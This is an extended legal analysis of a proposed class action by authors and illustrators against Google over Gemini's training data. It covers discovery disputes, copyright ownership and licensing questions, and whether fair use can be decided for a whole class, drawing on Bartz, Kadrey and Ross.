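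She also criticised Google, writing that it had been "somewhat intransigent," perhaps because it thought she would never certify a class. Google had called the class proceedings a "mirage." But she allowed the extra time mainly because the plaintiffs had first opened the training data in early July, and she thought reviewing it was plausibly relevant to certification. After this order, the plaintiffs would struggle to blame Google alone for any gaps in McCarron's work.

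The next dispute was about web addresses. Four of the 19 datasets came from web crawls but did not include the addresses. Google found earlier versions with addresses for three of them but not for the fourth, so anyone searching the fourth has to rely on its text.

Google had also converted some datasets to another file format to make them easier to use. The originals were tables with two columns, and an engineer copied only the one she understood to contain the training data. In one dataset, a different team had put web addresses in the other column, so the converted copy left them out. Google said the omission affected about three percent of the data by file size. It said the originals had been available throughout and that it had repaired the copies within days of finding the error.

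The plaintiffs said the missing information was critical to identifying copyrighted works and asked for a special master, an outsider whom a court appoints to supervise part of a case. Van Keulen would not consider appointing one but agreed to hear the dispute, according to Mealey's *No Special Master, But Judge Will Hear AI Metadata Discovery Issue* (2025). Google said she then refused most of what the plaintiffs wanted and ordered only limited practical help. Judge Lee later gave them three more weeks to file. They had asked for six, and Google had offered three as a compromise, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

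Both sides accepted samples at this stage but describe them differently. The plaintiffs call the datasets "highly curated" and complain that Google would not agree to produce any others. Google points out that the plaintiffs selected them. Both descriptions are partly true, because the plaintiffs chose from what Google had disclosed. Searching samples can show that a method works, but it will miss any book that appears only in a dataset nobody has searched.

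Google also objected to the burden of producing the extra datasets that the plaintiffs requested in October. It said the earlier production had already taken "many hundreds of engineering hours," according to Law360.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to make Google identify every work by the named plaintiffs and other class members in its training data, or produce enough evidence for them to do so. Van Keulen refused in December. The only way to identify the works was to examine the datasets Google had already produced, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen denies Plaintiffs' motion* (2025). In February 2026 she denied three more requests made in the last days before the discovery deadline, according to JD Supra's *AI Copyright Cases Spotlight Key Discovery Practice Issues*. Judge Lee paused all discovery later that month.

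### Google says it has no list

At the hearing on 20 February, Google's lawyer David Kramer said the company did not keep lists of the individual works it used to train Gemini. Lesley Weaver, representing the plaintiffs, replied that this "doesn't make sense." She argued that Google was trying to make a better cake and was "keeping track of what is in the recipe," Courthouse News Service reported. She wanted more evidence from Google to identify the training sets.

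Kramer and Weaver may both be right. The plaintiffs' exhibits include data cards, which are summaries of datasets, and internal approvals for using data in particular models, so Google evidently tracks datasets. But a dataset can contain billions of web pages, and Google could know that it went into Gemini without having a list of the novels inside it.

A collection of e-books from publishers would normally include titles, authors and ISBNs, because a bookseller needs them. If Google trained on such a collection, the plaintiffs could assemble much of the list from those records, even though Google never made one. This would be much harder with text scraped from the web, which probably comes with poorer records.

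Google had agreed in September 2025 not to dispute, for class certification, that the named plaintiffs' works were in its training data. The eight plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that point now, though Google can still contest it at trial. The agreement doesn't cover the works of the thousands of others they want to represent.

Google's main response is that even a perfect list would not justify a class action. It argued that a court would still have to decide who owned each work, whether its registration was valid, whether a licence allowed the use and whether the owner had sued in time. This is logically correct, because finding a novel in a dataset does not show who holds the rights. But a reliable list would greatly help to prove copying, which is a large part of every member's claim. The remaining work would depend mostly on how hard it is to prove ownership.

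Google also argued in September that the plaintiffs did not need to catalogue every work before seeking certification, because they could use a sample to argue that a full search would be feasible later. Five months later, Kramer asked how anyone could know which works were covered. The two positions are compatible if Google objects that the plaintiffs lack a workable method, but hard to reconcile if it objects only that no list exists yet.

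### What the court needs before certification

The Ninth Circuit does not treat ascertainability, the ability to identify class members, as a separate requirement for class certification. The two sides disagree about what that implies.

The disagreement came up when the plaintiffs tried to exclude the testimony of William Patry, Google's expert on copyright ownership. They said his report was about administrative feasibility, which the Ninth Circuit had ruled out as a requirement in *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017). Google (2026) replied that the court had rejected feasibility only as a separate test, and that a judge must still consider it under the ordinary conditions of Rule 23, especially when deciding whether a class action is superior to other ways of handling the claims. Google has the better reading, since Rule 23(b)(3) expressly lists the likely difficulties of managing a class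 action as a factor to consider.

*Briseno*, which was about cooking oil labeled "100% Natural", also presented an easier problem. Few people keep receipts for cooking oil, but most know whether they have bought a particular brand and can say so when they claim their money. A novelist knows that she wrote and registered a book, but she does not know whether Google trained on it, so her sworn statement could not establish that.

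For the same reason, the plaintiffs cannot wait until after they win to identify class members. Finding the novel in Google's data shows that its author belongs to the class and is also the evidence that Google copied her book. The plaintiffs do not need a complete list now, but they must persuade Judge Lee that their method would work for people whose books and pictures McCarron has not yet looked for. If the method matched a million books and one match in a hundred were wrong, Google would have to be able to challenge the 10,000 mistaken matches.

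Judge William Alsup faced a similar objection in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to his *Order on Class Certification*, Anthropic said it would be a "litigation nightmare" to determine which books it had downloaded and who owned them. He certified a class anyway, but excluded books from a collection called Books3 because their identifying information was poor. The plaintiffs say Google's records are much more detailed, but they blacked out the explanation. If Judge Lee follows the same approach, the Books Class has a better chance of being certified than the Images Class, and books that came with catalogue records are more likely to be included than books scraped from the web.

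## Do ownership and Google's licences differ too much from work to work?

Even if McCarron's team could find every novel in Google's data, it would still be unclear who owns each one and whether Google had permission to use it. That depends on publishing contracts, employment agreements and the terms people accept when they use Google's services.

Google filed its opposition to certification on 20 November 2025 and restated much of its argument two months later, when Cengage and Hachette tried to join the case. Google's *Opposition to Publishers' Motion to Intervene* (2026) argues that individual questions would outweigh the common ones and warns of a trial over "millions of contested copyright infringement claims."

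The argument is strongest when combined with the rule in *Dukes* that a court cannot certify a class by assuming the defendant will give up its defences to individual claims. Google could therefore insist on challenging any ownership claim it had reason to doubt. If the class covered a million works and a jury spent ten minutes on each, the jury would need about 111 years, sitting six hours a day for 250 days a year.

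No judge would hold that trial, because most owners' claims to their books are probably undisputed. If only one work in a thousand needed ten minutes, the same jury would finish in 28 days. Much of the disagreement about predominance is therefore about how often real disputes would arise, which nobody seems to have measured.

Chang (2025), in a New York University law journal, argues that courts cannot certify the vast majority of proposed AI copyright classes seeking actual damages, partly because each work raises individual questions. This argument applies less directly here because the plaintiffs mainly want statutory damages, but they still have to prove ownership.

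### How ownership gets complicated

The person who creates a work normally owns the copyright at first. The main exception is a work made for hire, where the law treats the employer or commissioning company as the author from the start. It covers anything employees create as part of their jobs. The exception covers a freelancer's work only if both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire and the work belongs to a category listed in the Copyright Act, such as a translation or illustrations for someone else's book.

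An owner can also sell the copyright or divide it. A novelist might grant one publisher an exclusive licence to print the book, sell the film rights to a studio and keep everything else. An exclusive licence counts as a transfer of the rights it covers, so the novelist's name can stay on the registration after she has transferred the right to reproduce the book.

Google found this problem in the small sample of ten books that Cengage and Hachette wanted to sue over. The Copyright Office's records list the publishers as owners of only four. The record for one of Cengage's textbooks, *Principles of Economics*, lists the economist N. Gregory Mankiw as the owner. The publishers say they acquired the other six books by assignment, and a court would have to read those contracts to check.

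The plaintiffs include beneficial owners in their classes partly to avoid choosing between authors and publishers. A beneficial owner can sue, and the judge can order that owner to notify anyone else with an interest in the book. But royalties alone do not make someone a beneficial owner. In *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a television composer could not sue over music he had written as works for hire, even though his contract entitled him to royalties. So a royalty statement alone would not show that an illustrator belongs in the class.

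### Google's attacks on the named plaintiffs

Google used the named plaintiffs as examples of these problems. At the February hearing, David Kramer said that Hope Larson did not own the copyright in the cover image of her graphic novel *Chiggers*, so Google could not have infringed her rights by copying it. He also accused her of mischaracterising her ownership of another title. He said she had admitted under oath, when Google's lawyers questioned her, that it was a "work for hire" and that she did not own the copyright, Courthouse News Service reported.

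Larson could own the story and drawings inside *Chiggers* but not its cover, and she would still have a claim as a book author. The cover matters more for the Images Class, because book covers often appear online as separate pictures. If the cover were the only image she relied on and she did not own it, she could not represent visual artists. Her claim to the other title looks hopeless if Kramer described her testimony accurately.

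Steve Almond may share his rights with a publisher. Hachette published some of the books he is suing over, and Google subpoenaed it in March 2025 for information about its contracts and any ownership it has. Google argues that if Almond cannot sue without his publisher, that shows why a court would have to examine every book. It also says that neither he nor Kirsten Hubbard named a publisher in the court filings where plaintiffs disclose who else has an interest in the case. Hubbard dropped her claims shortly before the certification motion.

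Almond's position seems stronger than Larson's. If he transferred rights to Hachette for royalties, he can sue as a beneficial owner. The Ninth Circuit has also limited how far an accused infringer can exploit unclear paperwork. In *Jules Jordan Video v. 144942 Canada* (2010), it would not let the defendants argue that a filmmaker's company owned his films as works for hire, because the filmmaker and his company did not disagree about who owned them. Google can still demand proof that a class member owns each work, but it may not succeed in disputing ownership when the author and publisher agree about it.

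Google says the flaws in the named plaintiffs' claims would also arise in "an untold number" of other claims. That supports its argument on predominance but makes it harder to call Larson atypical, since thousands of other illustrators would have the same problems. The Ninth Circuit treats a named plaintiff as atypical when defences unique to that person threaten to become the focus of the case. If Larson's problems are unusual, the judge could reject her as a representative and keep the others.

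### The testimony of William Patry and Ryan Sullivan

William Patry, Google's expert on ownership, wrote *Patry on Copyright*, a treatise that federal judges often cite. He was Google's senior copyright counsel for more than 17 years and now works at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, where he represents other technology companies in AI copyright suits.

In his report, Patry describes the ownership disputes he has seen. Two people may both claim to own a book, or may own it jointly. Copyright can pass to a spouse through marriage or to descendants after a death. An author may have taken back rights she sold, which the Copyright Act generally allows after 35 years. Some works are "orphans," meaning nobody can identify the owner. Registrations also cause problems, because a single registration can cover a collection of works with different owners and publication dates.

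Patry also thinks the Copyright Office checks too little for its records to be reliable. He estimated that about 110 examiners handle 500,000 applications a year and concluded that each must review about 50,000. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude the Testimony of William Patry and Ryan Sullivan* (2025), the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, Weaver and Saveri, pointed out that those figures work out to about 4,500 each. They added that his source counted registered works instead of applications and did not give the number of examiners.

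Google blamed the error on an extra zero and said 4,500 was still far more than the 90 or so applications a patent examiner reviews each year. The comparison isn't very informative, because patent examiners must decide whether an invention is new. But 4,500 a year is about 18 every working day, which leaves little time to investigate who owns a novel.

The plaintiffs answered Patry with a rebuttal report by Mark Seeley, submitted with their reply brief in December 2025. Seeley said that applicants must certify their answers under penalty of perjury and supply more than 30 pieces of information. The Office corresponds with applicants about more than a fifth of applications. These safeguards probably prevent many false claims, but they do not keep records up to date. If an author registered a novel correctly in 2015 and sold the copyright in 2018, the certificate would still name her.

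Patry's point about mistakes is weaker. He wrote that registrations containing inaccurate information "can be and often are invalidated in litigation." But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), an honest mistake about the facts or the law does not invalidate a registration, so many errors would not affect the outcome.

Michael Smith, the plaintiffs' economist, says that common evidence shows a working market for licences. Ryan Sullivan, Google's economist, argues that Smith's evidence describes individual deals whose outcomes depend on the works involved. He also criticises Smith for treating Google's use as unauthorised when Google says it had licences for some of the material and that fair use covered its copying.

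The plaintiffs asked Judge Lee to exclude both experts. They said Patry gave legal opinions that only a judge may give, had a strong interest in helping Google and did not claim to have studied any copyright records for his report. They accused Sullivan of assuming that Google was right about fair use and not explaining which individual inquiries a court would need.

Google replied on 6 January 2026 that Patry described common disputes without advising the judge how to decide them. The plaintiffs could have questioned him under oath but chose not to. Google also said that Sullivan had only called fair use a disputed issue, and that Sullivan's job was to assess Smith's report. There is no public sign of a ruling on either expert.

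Excluding Patry would probably change little. Judge Lee already knows that people can sell or inherit copyrights, and Google can still use the named plaintiffs' contracts as examples. The more serious weakness of Patry's report is that it lists possible disputes without showing how common they are. The plaintiffs prefer Judge Alsup's prediction in *Bartz* that "very few disputes over ownership will arise," but he was also judging from experience.

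### Did users already give Google permission?

Anthropic had downloaded the books in *Bartz* from pirate libraries, so it could hardly argue that their authors had agreed. Google can argue that some did, because many authors and artists use its services. Bloomberg Law reported that Google's licences for content on its platforms were the main focus of the February hearing.

People who upload files to Google accept its terms of service. They keep their copyright but give Google a worldwide licence to copy and adapt what they upload. For many years, the permitted purposes have included operating and improving Google's services and developing new ones.

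Publishers can also supply digital books under separate contracts that let Google show previews or sell e-books. In the *Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs blacked out most of their account of how Google obtained books but left visible their assertion that "there is no license for AI use."

Kramer used Sarah Andersen as an example, arguing that she had uploaded her illustrations to Google and that Google did not need to ask for her consent again. He admitted that the licence language was sweeping but called it clear. The judge's remark that the language had "set me on my heels" suggests that its breadth surprised her, but it doesn't reliably indicate how she will interpret the licence, because a judge can dislike a broad contract and still enforce it.

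Google has a reasonable argument based on the ordinary meaning of the licence. Gemini is a Google service, and Google developed it by copying text and images. A licence to develop new services does not obviously exclude a chatbot just because nobody had one when the user accepted the terms.

But the Ninth Circuit reads copyright licences narrowly and assumes that the owner keeps any right the licence does not grant. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), it held that a 1969 licence to show a film on television did not allow the studio to sell the film on videocassettes, which were not yet a home product when the parties signed. An illustrator who stored her drawings on Google Drive in 2015 could make a similar argument about image generators. Her case would be harder than Cohen's because she agreed that Google could develop new services.

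Google's express AI licences with some rightsholders also weaken its argument somewhat, because a company has less reason to negotiate for permission it already has. It might still pay for certainty, cleaner files or works nobody had uploaded. Permission to improve an existing service seems a weak basis for training a general model, but permission to develop new services is a more serious defence.

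Even if Google is right about what the terms mean, they would not cover every work in its data. A fan who uploads one of Andersen's cartoons cannot license it, because the fan does not own it. If Andersen uploaded some of her cartoons herself, that would not give Google rights to the rest. If she uploaded a cartoon but Google trained on a copy from somebody else's website, Google could argue that she had licensed the cartoon itself, and she could reply that she had licensed only Google's use of her file.

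Kramer also mentioned that Andersen had a licence with Mattel for a children's book. An artist who gives one company exclusive rights in a drawing cannot give the same rights to Google, so if the licence was exclusive, the court might have to read the contract to tell whether her upload gave Google permission.

### Could a judge interpret the terms once?

Google's defence of its terms is in tension with its opposition to a class. If the terms are as clear as Kramer says, they should mean the same thing for Andersen as for any other artist who accepted them. Judge Lee could then interpret them in a single ruling, which could defeat a very large number of claims against Google.

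Similarly, in another case in the same federal district, a court certified a nationwide class of people who had used the free version of Google Apps. Judge P. Casey Pitts later adopted Google's interpretation of the contracts and ruled against the whole class, according to Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026). The contracts let Google stop providing the software "at any time and for any reason."

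A California state court took a similar approach when it certified a class of Android users. *California Superior Court Certifies Class of Android Users* (Inside Class Actions, 2023) explains that the court held express consent could be decided for the whole class because the terms did not vary materially between users. The court accepted that implied consent could require individual decisions, since it depends on what each person knew, but found that Google had not shown that enough class members knew the relevant facts and silently agreed.

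These cases suggest that Google could oppose the class more effectively with evidence of what people did than with the wording of its terms. An artist who read about AI training and kept uploading, for example, might have consented when another artist did not. But standard documents don't guarantee certification. In June 2025, another federal judge in the district refused to certify a class in *Calhoun v. Google LLC*, a suit over Google's promises about the data it would collect from Chrome users.

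The copyright case is also harder than the Google Apps case, where everyone in the class had used the service. Many novelists in the Books Class may never have uploaded their books to Google. The judge could decide what the terms mean for everyone who accepted them, but she would still need to know who those people were and which works they had uploaded.

### What subclasses could settle

Miller reported that Judge Lee asked both sides whether she could certify several classes given the licensing issues. Separate classes would work best where Google used standard documents. If Google changed its terms of service several times, the court could interpret each version and apply the result to everyone who had accepted it. The court could do the same with publisher contracts if many publishers signed the same form. It would need to consider individually negotiated contracts with large publishers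 separately, but Google has copies of them, and one contract may cover thousands of books.

Separating out the people who uploaded their works would be harder. Magistrate Judge van Keulen had to order the writers to provide their email addresses so that Google could look for their accounts. Doing this for a whole class would mean collecting owners' email addresses and searching their files for registered works. Excluding every uploaded work would avoid arguments about the terms but require the same search. The court could ask owners about their Google accounts on a claim form, though Google would presumably want to check the answers before paying anyone.

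Copyright records could settle many of the simpler ownership questions. Applicants for registration must disclose whether a book is a work made for hire, and a claimant who isn't the author must explain how they got the copyright. A class limited to registered owners would therefore be fairly easy to manage. But it would exclude authors whose publishers registered the copyright, and the plaintiffs tried to include those authors as beneficial owners.

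Some disputes would remain however the judge defined the class. Records cannot show whether a co-author contributed enough to own half a book, or whether an illustrator really signed a work-for-hire agreement. The plaintiffs answer that the common questions can still predominate. They rely on *Olean*, which allows a class even if the court must separately try "some affirmative defenses peculiar to some individual class members." A licence is normally an affirmative defence, but ownership is part of the plaintiffs' own claim, so the quotation helps them less on ownership. For that issue, they cite the *Napster* case, in which a judge certified a class although ownership and registration would require "a work-by-work inquiry."

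Google says the judge had invited the plaintiffs to explain how a court could resolve such questions for the whole class, and that they never did. The plaintiffs submitted a proposed trial plan with their motion and say the trial would be straightforward.

Google also objects that co-owners would have to divide any statutory damages, since the law allows only one award per work. This seems less of an obstacle to a trial, because a novel's author and publisher could divide the award afterwards without changing what Google owed.

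As a fallback, the plaintiffs request a class limited to the elements of the copyright claim. This does not solve the problem, because ownership is one of those elements. Judge Lee could instead certify only the questions of whether Google copied the works and what its standard terms allow. The answers would bind every owner, but each would still have to prove ownership and any other individual facts before recovering money.

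## Can fair use be decided for everyone at once?

Google's fair use defence could defeat the claims of every class member, even authors who can prove they own their books and never licensed them to Google. A court would have a strong reason to certify a class if it could decide the defence once for everybody, but Google's argument about predominance would be much stronger if the court had to weigh the defence separately for each novel, textbook and cartoon.

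In the *Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs argue that all four fair use factors concern Google's conduct, its AI products or their general effect on the market. They also say it is "settled" that a defendant cannot use affirmative defences to defeat certification. That claim goes too far, given the rule in *Dukes* on individual defences. Their stronger argument is that fair use works in the same way against every class member.

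In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a case about Google's copying of Java code, the Supreme Court held that judges make the final decision on whether a use is fair. But a jury may first have to settle facts, such as how much the defendant copied and whether the copying harmed a market. Judge Lee could rule once on how the law treats training and still need a jury to decide facts that vary between works.

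### What Google used the works for

Under the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, courts mostly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does more than replace the original. Nearly all the evidence about why Google trained the models, what they do and how it earns money from them would come from Google itself. Google presumably had the same purpose for *Ghettoside* as for other books.

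Two federal judges in San Francisco have found training language models transformative. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models*) and compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* and described its training of the Llama models as "highly transformative." The thirteen authors in that case included novelists, a playwright and the comedian Sarah Silverman, who had written a memoir. Neither judge reached different answers for different kinds of book on whether the training was transformative.

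The court reached the opposite result in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, each pairing a legal question with passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes.

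In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial. He changed his mind in his *Memorandum Opinion* (February 2025) and ruled that Ross's use was not fair. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the headnotes and the amount used favoured Ross.

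On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed that the use was not fair. It was the first appeals court to decide a fair use case about AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had used the headnotes to compete with Westlaw, for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's own. The court found this use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

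The ruling does not bind Judge Lee, and Ross's system was very different from Gemini because it only returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, though lawyers expected people to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, was more hopeful for them in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

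Brinsa (2026) argues in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court cared much more about what Ross's model was for than about the training itself. If Judge Lee reads the decision that way, purpose may vary between works after all. An economist who wrote a textbook could say that students now ask Gemini to explain inflation, which is what the textbook is for. A novelist would find it harder to argue that Gemini serves the same purpose as her novel. The comparison between Gemini and the original work would therefore differ, even though Google's conduct would be the same in both cases.

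### Factual and creative works

Under the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. The Books Class would include novels and poetry, but also cookbooks, dictionaries and textbooks. Even the named plaintiffs' books differ, since Leovy reported on real murders and Almond wrote a novel.

The plaintiffs address this question very briefly in their motion. They say that books and images are squarely within the subject matter of copyright, but that is true of dictionaries as well as novels, so it does not answer the question.

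Still, this is probably a small obstacle. Andrea Bartz writes novels, while the other two authors in her case, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, write nonfiction. Judge Alsup weighed this factor against fair use for all three because all their books contained creative expression. The headnotes in *Ross* were much less creative. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists that among the differences between *Ross* and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Judge Bibas counted the factor in Ross's favour, but Ross still lost.

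If the difference did matter, a judge could divide the class by subject. Publishers and libraries already classify books as fiction or nonfiction, so nobody would have to read them all. Pictures would be harder to sort, because a photograph can be both a record of an event and a carefully composed work.

### How much Google copied

The third factor is the amount of the work that the defendant used. If Google's software put entire books through the same process, the plaintiffs could use its records to prove this for every book at once. That might not help them win. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted Anthropic's and Meta's copying of whole books, because a model learns more from a whole book than from an excerpt.

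Some works may have entered the training data only in part. A crawler might have found two chapters on a publisher's website, or a single panel of a comic. Somebody would have to compare each work with the data to find out, but McCarron's team would need to do much the same anyway to prove copying.

Courts also consider how much of the work reaches the public. Judge Bibas counted this factor in Ross's favour because its users never saw the headnotes. In *Kadrey*, the authors' own expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. Results like these can vary greatly between works. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, so a famous children's book may be far easier to extract than an obscure thriller.

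The plaintiffs' claim is about copies made in training, so they can prove infringement without testing Gemini's output for every book. Google might still want to show that Gemini rarely reproduces books, and could do so with a sample. A class member whose book Gemini did reproduce could then reasonably object that the sample misrepresents her case.

### Whether the copying harmed the market

Individual differences could matter most under the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work. The plaintiffs rely on Michael Smith, their economist, and Victoria Furniss, who describes licensing practice in the industry. In the motion, they say Smith used Google's internal analyses to show that Google harmed the market for class members' works. They argue that by avoiding licences, Google "artificially depressed" what AI companies would pay for such works.

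Furniss's evidence is that companies have recognised the commercial value of copyrighted material for AI training. The plaintiffs blacked out how, but the companies presumably bought licences. The plaintiffs also say that Google chose not to pay class members because it was too expensive. They have not made public any prices, estimate of lost income or breakdown by type of work. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Smith showed demand for an obscure novel, or only that some large publishers had something to sell.

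Sullivan's objection that licensing deals depend on the particular works is serious. A scientific publisher with thousands of recent textbooks in clean files could probably sell a licence to an AI company, but a writer with one out-of-print novel could not easily sell one alone. A photo agency might license a million pictures in a single contract, while an illustrator with twelve registered drawings may never have received an offer.

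Different prices do not mean different markets, however. The plaintiffs cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which scientific publishers sued an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, counted the lost licence fees as harm, partly because the publishers had set up a shared system for selling photocopying licences. The two sides had agreed to examine eight articles copied by one researcher instead of everything that hundreds of researchers had copied. If a similar system could have licensed books for AI training, a novelist could lose licence income without ever negotiating with Google.

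Judges disagree about whether to count lost training licences as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused. The reasoning is that Google would owe a fee only if its use were unfair, so treating the unpaid fee as proof of unfairness is circular. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data as well as harm to Westlaw, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. If Judge Lee sided with Alsup and Chhabria, much of Smith's and Furniss's evidence would lose its value, but so would Google's objection that licensing markets differ, because those markets would no longer count.

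### The theory that AI floods the market

Judge Chhabria was more interested in another harm, which he called market dilution. A language model can quickly produce huge numbers of romance novels, travel guides and magazine articles, and these can compete with a human author's book for readers without copying a passage from it. He thought that market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence.

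Meta won because the authors had barely argued this theory and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria wrote that they "made the wrong arguments." He also pointed out that the case was not a class action, so his ruling affected only the thirteen authors who sued and left others free to sue Meta with better evidence.

Judge Alsup had rejected the theory two days earlier. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

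Market dilution could be difficult to prove for a class, because Chhabria expected it to vary from author to author. He thought AI-written books would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie but might stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. By the same reasoning, a writer of formulaic romances could suffer more than a celebrated novelist. Image generators may threaten a greeting-card illustrator more than a photographer whose prints hang in galleries.

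An economist could study these effects by genre without examining every title. If sales of romance novels fell as AI-written ones appeared, and sales of biographies did not, that would be common evidence for each group. But the visible parts of the plaintiffs' motion focus on licences and on purchases that Google avoided. Unless Smith covers dilution in the passages the plaintiffs blacked out, they have not yet shown how they would measure it.

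The *Kadrey* authors asked Judge Chhabria in 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already given different answers to a new question, as reported in Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind both him and Judge Lee. If the Ninth Circuit ruled on whether dilution or lost licences count, Judge Lee would know which facts a jury needs to hear.

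Another Third Circuit decision shows how much can depend on proof of harm. In April 2026, five months before *Ross*, the court found that UpCodes was probably making fair use of building standards it had republished word for word. The standards had become part of the law, and UpCodes published them so that people could read the law. But the result also depended on ASTM, which owned the standards, failing to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. In *Ross*, by contrast, some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

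### Training on a book and keeping a pirated copy

An AI company may have a good defence for training on a book but a bad one for how it got the book. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) explains that Anthropic bought and scanned printed books but also knowingly acquired books from pirate websites. The company kept both kinds in a central library, including books it might never use for training.

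Judge Alsup therefore ruled on several uses separately, as Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains. He found that training was fair use, and so was converting the printed books Anthropic had bought into digital files, because each file replaced a paper copy. He ruled that keeping pirated books was not fair use. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* quotes him: "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library." Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and its plan to train on some of them did not excuse downloading them all.

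Judge Chhabria did not separate downloading from training so sharply. Meta had also downloaded books from shadow libraries, but he considered the downloading in light of its purpose, which was training. In his view, the source of a book can still matter, for example if the downloads helped the pirates, but a pirated source does not automatically make the download a separate infringement that fair use cannot excuse.

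Judge Lee will have to choose between these approaches if the case gets that far. The plaintiffs prefer Alsup's approach to piracy. They cite *BMG Music v. Gonzalez* (2005) and the *Napster* case to argue that downloading something to avoid paying for it is not fair use. Those cases are an imperfect match, since the people who downloaded the songs listened to them, just as they would have listened to copies they had bought.

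Under Alsup's approach, the source of each book would matter, and the subclasses in the Books Class would let a court treat each source separately. The plaintiffs would also need to show what Google kept. If a crawler collected a pirated novel and Google deleted the file after training, Google could argue that it never built a permanent library like Anthropic's. Evidence about Google's storage practices should be the same for most books, even if the books came from different sources.

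### Google's victory over book scanning in 2015

Google has already won a major fair use case about books, *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). It had scanned more than 20 million books, mostly from university libraries, without asking the copyright owners. Anyone could search the full text, but Google showed only snippets of about an eighth of a page. The Second Circuit held that this was fair use.

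The court considered the purpose highly transformative because the search tool gave people information about books, such as which ones used a particular phrase, rather than the books themselves. Google had to copy each book in full to make the search work, but it limited what users could see, for example by permanently blocking one page in ten, so that nobody could piece together a useful substitute for the book.

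Google can use this decision to argue that a company may copy entire books, for profit and without permission, to build something new. It can add that readers of Gemini's answers do not normally see the books at all. The plaintiffs can reply that Google's search tool helped people find books and perhaps buy them, whereas Gemini can write text that competes with them. The court had no reason to consider such competition in 2015, because the search tool did not write new text. The plaintiffs can also point out that Google scanned copies that libraries had lawfully acquired.

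The decision is also useful on certification, because the court assessed the whole scanning programme without analysing each book. It did notice differences between types of book, such as dictionaries and cookbooks, for which Google had turned off snippets because a snippet might be all a reader wanted. The court also accepted that a student might learn from a snippet what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and no longer need the biography, but it did not count that lost sale because copyright does not protect facts.

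The same point could matter for Gemini. If people stop buying a history book because a chatbot tells them the dates they need, the author loses money, but copyright law may not recognise that loss. Novelists would not have this problem. Judge Lee could explain the rule once, but a jury might still have to estimate how much of the harm to nonfiction came from people wanting only facts.

Formally, the 2015 decision decided only the named plaintiffs' claims, because the Second Circuit had set aside class certification two years earlier.

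### Judge Lee's other fair use case

Judge Lee is considering fair use in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics. In March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

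PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, and that users were responsible for any lyrics in Claude's answers. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argued that Anthropic had no justification for copying their lyrics if, as it had stated, it had no particular need for them.

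That exchange could easily recur in the Google case. An AI company that says it needed an enormous amount of text, and no book in particular, describes all the books in the same way. This may help its fair use defence, but it weakens the argument that purpose is an individual question.

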